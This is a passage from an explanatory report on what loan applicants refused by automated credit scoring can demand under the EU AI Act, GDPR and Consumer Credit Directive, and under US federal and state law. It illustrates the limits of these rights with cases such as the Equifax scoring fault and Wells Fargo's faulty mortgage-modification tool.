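Under the Act, a bank may refuse a loan before anyone has looked at the file. The contrast with the rules on biometric identification is hard to explain otherwise. That doesn't mean the Act relies on review at the customer's request, because neither Article 14 nor Article 26 gives the customer a right to one. The bank must oversee the system even if no customer complains, so a bank where people only reviewed decisions after complaints would break the Act.

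The effect of the required oversight depends on whether people notice and correct the software's mistakes. Lawmakers included automation bias in Article 14, acknowledging that people may fail to do this, and experiments on human overseers also give reason to doubt that they will.

### Article 86 gives an explanation but no new decision

Article 86 is the provision that comes closest to helping an individual customer. A person can request an explanation from a deployer that has made a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article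 86*).

Article 86 does not require the bank to reconsider its decision. It gives the customer no right to present new evidence, speak to someone who can change the result, or receive a new decision, and it sets no deadline for the explanation. The customer can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, but that authority enforces the AI Act and does not decide loan applications.

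The GDPR's right to an explanation covers only solely automated decisions, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions that a person made on the basis of the software's output. However, Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. A customer refused by software alone will therefore normally use the GDPR, and one refused consumer credit in a partly automated decision will use the Consumer Credit Directive.

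Article 86 therefore has a fairly small role for bank customers, mainly in mortgages. Suppose an underwriter refuses a mortgage after considering the bank's score and the rest of the file. The refusal is not solely automated, and the Consumer Credit Directive does not cover mortgages. Article 86 would entitle the applicant to learn what part the score played. If the explanation revealed a mistake, the applicant could have the data corrected under the GDPR, but neither that law nor the AI Act would require the bank to have a second person review the refusal.

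Article 86 may also fail to cover loans refused because of a credit bureau's score. The European Commission considers a bureau's scoring system high-risk even if another company uses the score, but Article 86 applies only to a decision "taken by the deployer". The bureau operates the system but does not refuse the loan, and a bank that only buys the score may argue that it does not operate the system and so is not the deployer. The Court of Justice closed a similar gap under the GDPR in the SCHUFA judgment and could interpret Article 86 similarly, but the wording does not guarantee this.

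BEUC, which represents more than 40 national consumer organisations, campaigned for Article 86 but now worries that companies will satisfy it with empty phrases. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) warns that the right could become "a purely formal obligation" unless the EU issues clear guidelines. BEUC wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and wants any company that believes it owes no explanation to have to say why within a short, fixed time.

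BEUC also wants the explanation to help people recognise possible breaches of the Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight or the use of biased data, so that they can decide whether to complain to the authorities. It bases this on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which linked the GDPR's right to an explanation to the right to contest.

Requiring banks to give explanations without a request would help customers who suspect nothing and so would not ask for one. The idea that an explanation should reveal breaches of the Act fits the text less well. Article 86 covers the system's role and the main elements of one decision, which would not normally include how the provider tested its training data. A bank could accurately explain why it refused a loan without mentioning that testing.

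Lawmakers amended the Act six months after BEUC's paper but left Articles 85 and 86 unchanged. The amended Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on several subjects, including the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties in Article 26, but does not specifically require any on Article 86. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 deal only with which systems are high-risk.

### When the rules apply

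Articles 14, 26 and 27 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain these articles, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. This was mainly because technical standards were late and member states had not yet set up all the necessary authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

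The rest of the Act largely kept its timetable. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that general application began on 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, and artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the same start date for it. But Article 86 applies only to decisions based on a high-risk system, and Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. It is therefore unsettled whether a customer can already use Article 86.

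If the mortgage applicant requests an explanation under Article 86 in December 2026, the bank can reply that no scoring system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies. The applicant can answer that Article 86 refers directly to the systems in Annex III, that lawmakers could have postponed it but did not, and that a bank can explain a refusal without a technical standard.

Even if the applicant wins that argument, the bank has another. Under the amended Article 111(2), "this Regulation" applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date, December 2027, only if the design changes significantly from that date onwards. Operators include deployers such as the bank, and the Regulation includes Article 86. On this wording, the bank does not yet have to explain decisions made by a scoring system in use in December 2026. The applicant could object that the grace period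 should not take away an individual's right, since the preamble to the amendment discusses it mainly in terms of providers' duties and certification. The wording favours the bank, but a court could still accept the applicant's view.

Under Article 111(2), a bank that starts using a scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to comply with the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design never changes, but private banks have no final date. According to the European Parliament and Council, the exemption extends to later copies of the same type and model, so a software company could keep selling an unchanged product to new banks. The amendment moved the cut-off from August 2026 to December 2027, which gives banks 16 more months to bring systems under the exemption.

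Banks update their credit models as borrowers and economic conditions change. Replacing a simple scorecard with a different kind of model would probably be a significant change, but it is less clear whether recalculating the weights with newer repayment data would be. The Act's preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which depends partly on whether the provider planned the change in its original compliance assessment. Systems from before the cut-off may have no such assessment, which makes the test hard to apply to them. If routine recalculation is not a significant change, many customers will still depend on the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive, which apply regardless of the system's age.

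## What can a refused applicant in the United States demand?

Federal law lets a refused applicant demand the lender's main reasons and have errors in the credit report corrected. It does not entitle the applicant to have a person reconsider the application. From January 2027, Colorado will require lenders to offer such a review in some cases. California's rules also provide for an appeal to a person, but they will cover few bank loans.

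### When the lender must give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending. It also requires lenders to explain refusals, because applicants who do not know the reason can hardly tell whether it was lawful. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. Section 1002.9 requires lenders to give applicants an adverse action notice, whether software or a person made the decision.

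BankersOnline's *Part 1002*, a copy of the regulation, defines adverse action to include refusing credit in substantially the amount or on substantially the terms requested. Closing an existing account can also count. The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, meaning one with all the information the lender normally considers, according to the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. For an existing account, the 30 days run from the adverse action, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *ECOA and FCRA Adverse Action Notice Overview* (2025).

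The lender does not have to put its reasons in this notice. According to the Federal Reserve Board (2011), which used to write Regulation B, the Act lets the lender instead tell applicants that they have a right to the reasons. Applicants then have 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to answer. Someone who completes an application on 1 March might hear of the refusal on 31 March, ask for the reasons the same day and receive them on 30 April.

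A lender owes no reasons under ECOA if the applicant accepts a counteroffer, because the law does not then treat the decision as adverse. Suppose an applicant asks for $5,000 and the software offers $2,000. If the applicant accepts, the lender need not explain why it withheld the other $3,000. If the applicant does not accept, the lender must send a notice within 90 days of the offer, unless the offer already included one. An applicant who badly needs money and takes the $2,000 may therefore never learn that another person's debts reduced the offer. A separate federal rule can require a notice when a credit report leads to a higher interest rate, but not merely because the loan is smaller.

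### What the reasons must contain

The lender must give the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. Under section 1002.9, it cannot simply say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. If a policy rule rejects everyone who has been bankrupt, the notice must mention the bankruptcy. If the score does not settle the application and an underwriter then refuses it, the reasons must come from both the score and the underwriter's assessment.

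A score combines many factors, so the lender needs a method for picking out the principal ones, and the CFPB's commentary allows several. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who just passed. Suppose the applicant with a score of 478 received 10 points for recent credit applications and 50 for payment history, and those who just passed averaged 60 and 80. The shortfalls are 50 and 30 points, so recent credit applications rank first.

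Another accepted method compares the applicant with the average for all applicants. If those averages were 62 and 110, the shortfalls would be 52 and 60, and payment history would come first. So two lenders could both follow the rules and give the same person reasons in a different order. If a lender lists only a few factors, the choice of method can also determine which ones it leaves out. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help.

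The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. According to the CFPB, it may list "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. In this applicant's case, it could list "number of recent applications" without mentioning that it had counted nine. This is less explanation than the EU's Court of Justice required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but American applicants often get it without having to ask.

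These rules require lenders to give reasons for a refusal but do not give applicants a right to human review. A lender complies if its software refuses the loan, selects accurate reasons and sends the notice without any employee opening the file. The notice must include the lender's name and address, but section 1002.9 does not require the lender to consider a reply. Applicants can sue over a missing or inaccurate notice and may win damages, but winning would not establish that the lender should have granted the loan.

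### Complex models and sample forms

Some lenders use models that combine hundreds of factors in ways their own staff find hard to explain. In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB held that a lender must give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal even if its model is too complex or opaque for the lender to understand. A lender that cannot identify those reasons therefore cannot lawfully use the model for that decision.

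The sample forms attached to Regulation B offer a checklist of common reasons. According to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, proper use of the forms satisfies the duty to state reasons. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB warned that ticking the nearest box is not proper use if the box does not describe the real reason. If a model marked applicants down for their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate explanation. An applicant given that reason might send in payslips that have no bearing on the refusal.

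The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. Lenders must still give specific reasons, because that duty comes from ECOA and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. The official commentary also remains, and it requires lenders to disclose the actual reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. It also forbids them to leave out any principal reason. These passages predate current AI models, but they contain no exception for complex models.

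Even so, applicants can no longer cite a current CFPB document that explicitly rejects the excuse of complexity, and have to build the argument from the older texts. A lender may also reasonably infer that the CFPB is now less likely to pursue it over a vague notice.

### Correcting the credit report

The applicant with a score of 478 now knows that recent applications mattered, but not that some of them belonged to another person. To find that out, the applicant needs the credit report, which the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) helps them get.

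A lender that refuses credit even partly because of a credit report must tell the applicant that it relied on the report and name the bureau that supplied it. If it used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of credit searches is one of them. Under the CFPB's commentary, these factors are separate from the principal reasons for refusal under ECOA, because a factor that lowered the bureau's score may not be a reason the lender refused the loan. Lenders often send both disclosures in one letter.

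The letter must also say that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. SCHUFA took a similar position in Germany, but the EU's Court of Justice rejected it for cases where lenders draw strongly on the score. In the United States, the applicant has to get the reasons from the lender and any corrections from the bureau.

According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, the applicant has 60 days from the notice to obtain more details about the negative information. During that time, they can get a free copy of the report from the bureau and compare its entries with their own records.

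If an entry is wrong, the applicant can dispute it with the bureau for free. The bureau generally has 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if the applicant sends more relevant information during that time. It must pass the dispute to the company that supplied the data, such as a card issuer, which must also investigate. The bureau must then correct or delete anything that proves inaccurate or incomplete, or that it cannot verify.

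The applicant can also write directly to the supplier. But the federal rules on direct disputes do not cover credit searches, so our applicant would have to go to the bureau about the searches that belong to someone else. And applicants can generally sue a supplier for a poor investigation only if they sent the dispute through the bureau.

If the investigation does not resolve the dispute, the applicant can add a short statement to the file. Scoring models generally do not use these statements, so a statement can help only if a person reads the report.

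A successful dispute corrects the data but leaves the refusal in place. If the applicant asks, the bureau must tell lenders that received the report in the past six months about the deleted entry. The lender that refused the loan may then learn that it relied on another person's credit searches, but the FCRA does not require it to reconsider. The applicant normally has to apply again, which may add another search to the report. By then a month or more has passed, and the lender may have changed its terms or its cut-off.

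The CFPB's withdrawals in May 2025 also affected this route. It withdrew a 2021 advisory opinion on "name-only matching", in which it had said that a credit reporting company does not use reasonable procedures if it assigns records to people by name alone. That practice can produce the kind of mistake in this applicant's report. The CFPB also withdrew Circular 2022-07, on how bureaus and suppliers should investigate disputes. The FCRA's requirements on accuracy and investigation still apply.

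### Asking the lender to look again

Many American lenders will reconsider a refusal even though federal law does not require it. Credit card issuers often do this by telephone. An employee asks about the reasons given for the refusal and may approve the card after the applicant clears up a discrepancy or verifies their income. If the applicant already has a card with the same issuer, the employee may offer to move part of that card's credit limit to the new one, so that the bank's total exposure stays the same.

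The lender sets the terms of reconsideration, which is the plainest form of review on request. It can limit reconsideration to certain products, impose a short deadline, tell staff never to override the score, or end the service without notice. Unlike a refusal under the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, a US refusal letter does not have to mention that review is available, so an applicant who doesn't think to call may never find out.

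The ban on discrimination also applies when a lender reconsiders a refusal. If its staff encouraged white callers to send more documents but only read the refusal out to Black callers, the lender could be breaking the law even if the software had scored everyone correctly.

### When the suspected error is discrimination

An applicant who accepts that every figure in the file is correct may still suspect that the lender's criteria disadvantage a particular group. Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", under which a practice that looked neutral but disproportionately harmed a group protected by ECOA could be unlawful even if the lender meant no harm. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it served a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not meet as well.

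The CFPB removed this test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, and the regulation now states that the Act does not provide for it. A claim under the new rule requires proof of intentional discrimination, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group. A neutral criterion can still be unlawful if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy for a characteristic such as race, intending to favour or disadvantage people.

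Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from one group and 40% from another, mainly because its model uses a factor that has little to do with repayment. Before the new regulation, an applicant could have based a claim on those figures. Now the applicant needs evidence of what the lender intended, which is more likely to be in its internal emails and design documents than in a refusal letter. A human review of this one application would probably not help either, because the reviewer would see that the score and cut-off were applied correctly.

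The CFPB argues that ECOA's wording does not support the effects test, and that following the statute matters more than lenders' and borrowers' reliance on the old rule. NCLC replies that regulators and courts read the Act as allowing the test for 50 years, while Congress amended it several times without objecting. It also relies on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Inclusive Communities*, which held that the Fair Housing Act covers discriminatory effects. The Court reasoned that anti-discrimination laws cover such effects when their text refers to the consequences of actions and when this interpretation fits their purpose. Much therefore depends on whether ECOA's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics covers consequences or only motives.

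The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, has asked a federal court in Washington to annul the rule. It argues that the rule conflicts with the Act and that the CFPB gave the public too little time to comment and did not adequately answer the objections it received. According to NCLC, the suit does not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. Applicants can also ask a court to interpret ECOA for itself, since federal courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

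Claims based on effects remain possible under other laws. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other loans secured on a home or used to improve one. Applicants for credit cards, car loans and personal loans have to rely on state law, which varies considerably. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong protections.

States can take action against lenders over automated decisions. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, which makes and refinances student loans. Earnest's model used the average default rate at the applicant's college as one factor. The attorney general alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or offered worse terms, and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. The attorney general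 also alleged that Earnest had a rule that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. The settlement required Earnest to test its models and strengthen its internal controls, but no court ruled on the allegations.

An applicant refused by Earnest would have struggled to build the case about college default rates on their own, because the college's rate could have been accurate and the pattern appeared only in a comparison of many applicants. The attorney general had the power to demand the data for that comparison.

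### Colorado's right to a human review

Unlike federal law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, gives people an opportunity for "meaningful human review and reconsideration" after certain automated decisions go against them. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and covers lending, jobs, housing and several other areas. It replaced a broader 2024 law that never took effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

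The 2024 law treated banks as compliant if their supervisors already examined them under comparable AI rules. The new law has no such exemption for banks, but it does exempt activities related to fraud prevention. This leaves much the same gap as the EU's AI Act for applicants whom a fraud check wrongly rejects.

The right applies even if software did not make the decision alone, as long as its output affected the outcome and was more than a trivial factor. An applicant would therefore qualify if an underwriter refused them after considering a low score, as they would under the EU's Consumer Credit Directive.

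Colorado's legislators defined the review in more detail than the EU's did. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not default to the software's result. They must also have enough information to understand the main factors behind that result. An employee who only confirms that the score was below 550 would not meet these requirements.

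Applicants can also have incorrect personal data corrected, but they cannot demand that a score or prediction itself be corrected. The applicant with a score of 478 could therefore have the other person's credit searches removed but could not insist on a particular new score. The reviewer could then reconsider the refusal using the corrected data, a step the FCRA lacks.

Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the lender must describe the part the software played and explain these rights. It can do this in its federal adverse action notice, but only if that notice contains everything Colorado requires, including a mention of the review.

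The main weakness is that a lender has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The legislature's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), leaves out this condition, and the law does not define it. A lender could argue that reviews are commercially reasonable only if they are profitable. If a good loan earns $100, a review costs $25 and one review in eight leads to a good loan, the lender spends $200 on reviews for every $100 it earns. That calculation does not count the harm to the customer from being refused.

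The attorney general's rules are supposed to settle how far such arguments can go. A draft from August 2026 listed factors for judging what is commercially reasonable. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the draft presumed that a review was required for severe and irreversible denials of basic human needs. A refused personal loan would rarely fit that description. The law firm Seyfarth noted that the draft also required, where feasible, a reviewer who was independent of the original decision-maker and could work without the software's help.

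The state replaced that draft in October and has since adopted final rules. These specify when a company may decline a request for human review and also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Customers may therefore also have a right to ask for a review of a bank's automated decision about an existing loan.

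AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, objected to the timetable. It told the state that lenders could not responsibly find and train reviewers, give them access to the evidence and set up the record-keeping "in a matter of weeks", and asked for nine to twelve months without enforcement. The October draft kept the January date. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, reported that the attorney general's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but objected that this statement neither defines those violations nor binds the office later.

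A customer whose bank ignores a request for review may have little recourse at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the new rights, and the law gives customers no new right to sue. Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can still be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

A lawsuit by xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, could delay enforcement further. LawFuel, a legal news site, reported in June 2026 that the state could not enforce the new law until 14 days after a court ruled on xAI's request to block it. The company was to file that request within 28 days of the final rules. If those terms still hold, banks will be legally required to offer reviews from 1 January, but the state may be unable to act against banks that do not.

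### California's human appeal

Businesses must comply with California's rules on automated decisions from the same day, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that many systems may fall outside them because the state's privacy law is limited in scope. The rules cover significant decisions, including those on lending, that a business makes without real human involvement. The business must let people opt out of having software decide, unless it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision and considers the information they provide.

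This appeal will rarely help someone refused a personal loan by a bank. California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, and this includes most of what people submit when they apply for consumer credit. It also exempts much of the credit reporting that the FCRA regulates. Data about a sole trader's application for a business loan may fall outside the first exemption, because the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act protects only customers who seek financial services for personal, family or household purposes.

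Colorado's law applies to several kinds of data that California exempts, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026). If a national bank refused two people the same personal loan in January 2027, the one in Colorado could therefore ask for a person to reconsider the decision, while the one in California would probably have only the federal notice, the dispute with the credit bureau and any reconsideration the bank chose to offer.

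## Which errors can a customer see?

Most of the rights described so far help only a customer who suspects a mistake. The applicant with a score of 478 could suspect one after seeing unfamiliar searches on the credit report. Other errors do not appear in the report or the refusal notice, and some affect customers who receive no notice.

| Error | Does the customer get a notice? | Would it reveal the error? |
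|---|---|---|
| Wrong personal data | Yes, after a refusal | Often, if it leads the customer to check the data |
| A misapplied rule or software fault | Yes, after a refusal | Only if a stated reason contradicts something the customer knows |
| A model that misjudges people like the applicant | Yes, after a refusal | No, because every stated reason can be accurate |
| Discrimination that appears only across many cases | Yes, after a refusal | No, because it covers one case |
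| A worse price or lower limit | Sometimes | Rarely |
| A wrong approval | No, only a loan agreement | Not at the time |
| An offer never made | No | No |

For a refused consumer loan in the EU, the last column assumes that the customer has asked for the reasons.

### Wrong data in the credit report

Customers find wrong personal data most easily, because they know which debts are theirs. The best-known study of how often this happens dates from 2012. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, had 1,001 people check their reports from the three national credit bureaus. A helper went through the reports with each participant, explained the entries and encouraged those who found a possible error to dispute it.

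About 26% of the participants found at least one possible error that could affect their score. After the disputes, the bureaus changed at least one report for 21% of participants. The score changed for 13%, and about 5% moved into a better risk band, which could have got them a cheaper loan.

These figures show what people can find with help, and someone reading a report alone after a refusal would probably find fewer errors. But the participants were ordinary consumers, and errors that lower a score should be more common among people a lender has just refused.

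In a 2015 follow-up, the FTC returned to 121 participants with unresolved disputes, and about 70% still believed that their report was wrong. The New York Attorney General (2022) cited the follow-up in testimony on credit reporting, along with a survey by the consumer organisation Consumer Reports in which 34% of nearly 6,000 volunteers found at least one error. When Consumer Reports repeated the exercise in 2024 with over 4,000 volunteers, 44% found an error and 27% found a serious one. The increase doesn't prove that credit reports got worse, because people who suspect a mistake are more likely to volunteer. Consumer Reports also didn't check each error with the bureau, whereas the FTC study did so through disputes.

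Data that never reach a credit report are harder to check. The customer whose address dates TSB recorded wrongly would not have found the mistake in a credit bureau's file. European customers can ask a bank for a copy of the data it holds on them, but US federal law gives customers no general right to see a lender's own file.

### How a lender gets reasons out of a score

Even when some of an applicant's data are wrong, the lender's stated reasons may concern other data. Suppose another applicant scores 530 at a lender with a cut-off of 550. The lender finds the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points with the average for people who just passed.

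| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 60 | 110 | 50 |
| Share of card limits in use | 90 | 120 | 30 |
| Late payments | 130 | 150 | 20 |
| Recent credit applications | 110 | 85 | None |
| Time in current job | 140 | 90 | None |
| Total | 530 | 555 | 25 |

Length of credit history comes first, but the applicant opened their first account two years ago and can only wait. If a third year added 15 points, the score would still be five points short. Paying the cards down from 80% of their limits to 60% would add 25 points and lead to an approval, even though card use lowered the score less than the short credit history did.

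Suppose the only late payment on the file belongs to someone else. Without it, the applicant would get 155 points for that factor and 555 in total, enough for approval. Yet it ranks third among the reasons for refusal, behind two accurate ones. If the lender listed only two reasons, the applicant would recognise both as true and might not check any further.

The advice to pay down the cards is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different decision. According to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an ideal one describes the smallest such change to the applicant's data.

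Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that principal reasons justify a decision by naming what counted most against the applicant, while counterfactuals help the applicant get a different decision next time. The American methods for choosing principal reasons compare applicants with an average rather than with the cut-off, so they tend to pick out large deficits and pass over near misses. Counterfactuals favour whatever is easiest to change, so they can hide that a decision depended mostly on something the applicant cannot change but may want to challenge.

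Advice on how to get approved can also fail. Barocas and colleagues give the example of an applicant who needs a higher income and changes jobs to get it. If the model also gives a higher score for time in the same job, the move may lower the applicant's score as much as the extra income raises it, and the lender may never have mentioned that factor.

Neither kind of explanation is clearly better for finding errors. Advice about card balances would have left out the wrong late payment, just as a list of two principal reasons would. A lender could give several counterfactuals, but it would still have to choose which ones. In the example, either paying down the cards or deleting the late payment is enough for approval, so neither change is necessary. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes a similar problem for models in general. Necessary reasons may not exist,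 while sufficient ones always exist but can be numerous, and both are usually hard to compute.

### Reasons the applicant cannot act on

Many newer models do not simply add up points, so lenders use separate methods to estimate how much each factor contributed. One method, SHAP, takes the difference between the applicant's result and a baseline result and divides it among the factors. Another, LIME, builds a simple model that imitates the complex one for cases similar to the applicant's.

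Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, tested whether reasons chosen in these ways would help people get credit. They trained models on three public lending datasets, covering 5,842, 1,000 and 120,268 people. For each person a model refused, they listed up to four reasons. They then checked whether changing each factor alone, to any value it could realistically take, would lead to approval.

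On the first dataset, from FICO, a fairly simple model refused 56% of people. Of those refused, 41% could have gained approval by changing one factor, 37% would have had to change at least two, and 22% could not have gained approval by any change. SHAP gave 77% of the refused applicants a list with no factor that would have worked alone, and LIME gave such a list to 93%. On the largest dataset, the figures for the same type of model were 47% for SHAP and 66% for LIME.

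Some refused applicants would have needed very odd advice to gain approval. In a version of the largest dataset that had more detailed figures, a more complex model refused a person who was using 99% of their available credit. It would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%. Another person, with a monthly income of 4,100, could have gained approval only by earning at least 581 less.

The percentages may not apply to any particular bank, because the researchers used their own models and a lender can rule out such reversals when it builds one. But the experiments show that a list can accurately reflect the factors a model used and still be useless as advice.

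Cheon and colleagues propose listing only factors that would lead to approval if the applicant changed them. This would make the letter more useful for the next application but could make it less useful for contesting the last one. A lender that left out every factor the applicant could not change would also leave out some that it had got wrong. Our applicant cannot undo nine credit searches, but might check them after seeing "recent applications" on the list.

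### Equifax sent lenders the wrong scores

All these methods start from the number the software produced. If that number is wrong, the reasons can be wrong too, and the customer may have no way of noticing.

According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), the credit bureau Equifax changed the code on one of its scoring servers on 17 March 2022. Some of the data used in a score, such as how long ago a customer missed a payment, depend on dates. After the change, the software measured these periods from a fixed date instead of the current date.

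Suppose a model penalises late payments for 18 months, and a customer paid late in June 2020. By late March 2022 the late payment was 21 months old and should no longer have counted. If the model measured its age from a fixed date in January 2021, it would have treated the payment as seven months old and lowered the score. The fault could also make a score too high, because a payment missed after the fixed date might not have counted at all.

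The new code produced "unexpected score values", according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement with Equifax. The company began investigating on 22 March, five days after the change, partly fixed the fault on 6 April and completed the repair on 8 April. The settlement does not record who first noticed the unexpected scores.

By Equifax's own analysis, the fault lowered more than 600,000 people's scores by at least 10 points, and 139,000 of them lost 25 or more. The CFPB concluded that thousands may have received worse credit terms as a result. Equifax (2022) pointed out that a changed score does not necessarily change a lender's decision. Another 10-point error would have made no difference to the applicant with 530 points, who would have failed anyway, but it would have put someone who should have scored 555 below the cut-off.

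A customer could hardly have spotted this from a refusal letter. The letter might have cited late payments, and the credit report, which the fault left unchanged, would have shown one. To see the mistake, the customer would have had to know that the model should have stopped counting that late payment. Checking the score with Equifax would not have helped during those three weeks. In New York, dozens of people paid the company to see their scores and got wrong ones, according to Hudson Valley Press' *AG Letitia James Secures $725,000 From Equifax*, a reprint of the state attorney general's announcement.

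A human reviewer at the bank would probably have missed the fault too. A new score requested before the repair could have had the same error, and a reviewer who relied on the score already in the file would have repeated the mistake even after 8 April.

In the same month, Equifax made another coding error, which customers could have seen. It duplicated debts in 46,400 credit files, so that a person with one debt in collection appeared to have two. Customers had already disputed these debts, so they had good reason to look at their reports again. Equifax fixed the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November.

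People with wrong scores depended on Equifax to disclose the error. By late May the company was telling lenders that the fault might have affected about 12% of scores, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022). That summer it offered to reimburse lenders and insurers that corrected their customers' rates, and dozens made corrections. In August a group of US lawmakers demanded to know why Equifax had not notified the consumers themselves, according to Senator Warren's office (2022). Equifax advised people who thought the fault had affected a credit decision to contact the lender, but this was of little use to people who had no reason to suspect an error.

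A class action over the fault led to a $100 million settlement in August 2026. It covers about 4 million people, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026). The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) includes anyone whose reported score or underlying data differed from the correct ones in either direction, so not all of them lost out. Equifax denies breaking the law. A court gave preliminary approval on 17 August, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). It will hold the final hearing on 22 January 2027, according to Gibbs Mura's *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action*.

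Equifax identified the people affected in 2022 by recalculating their scores with the corrected code and comparing them with the original scores, so nobody had to complain to be on the list.

### Wells Fargo's mortgage tool

For years, the American bank Wells Fargo used a faulty software tool to decide which borrowers in foreclosure qualified for a loan modification, a change of terms that makes a mortgage easier to repay. The tool overestimated attorneys' fees, which were a factor in the decision, so it rejected some borrowers who should have qualified.

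The bank found the error through an internal investigation, according to the trade publication Mortgage Daily, and fixed it in late 2015. It disclosed the error in August 2018, in a quarterly report to the US financial markets regulator. The bank had wrongly denied or failed to offer a modification to about 625 customers, and about 400 of them had lost their homes, the news agency AP (2018) reported. The bank had set aside $8 million to help those affected.

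Three months later, the total rose to about 870 customers and 545 foreclosures after a wider internal review found a related error in the same tool, according to the radio station WFAE (2018). Fortune (2018) reported that these cases dated from March 2010 to April 2018, when the bank introduced new controls. The problem had therefore continued after the bank repaired the first error in 2015.

Wells Fargo said there was no clear "cause and effect" between the error and the foreclosures, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals “Calculation Error” That Affected Customers’ Mortgage Loans* (2018). This is partly fair, because some borrowers would have lost their homes even with a loan modification, though nobody can now tell which ones.

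A borrower could have caught the mistake only if the letter stated the fee the tool assumed and the borrower knew the real one. A letter that reported only the rejection would have looked the same whether or not the rejection was correct. Some customers may not have received even that, since the total includes people to whom the bank never offered a modification. The bank sent the apology letters and cheques in 2018 and 2019, according to Keller Rohrback's *Customers Denied Loan Modifications Due to Wells Fargo Computer Error*, a law firm's appeal for clients. A borrower wrongly rejected in 2010 would have waited at least eight years for the explanation.

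### Why the bank may not know either

Equifax and Wells Fargo could find their errors because they could compare the wrong figure with a correct one. If a model misjudges a group of people, there may be no correct figure to compare. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 25% of recent immigrants with short credit histories will default, when only 8% would. The bank refuses 1,000 of them. Every item in their files is accurate and the software works as designed, yet about 920 of these refusals are wrong in the sense that the customer would have repaid.

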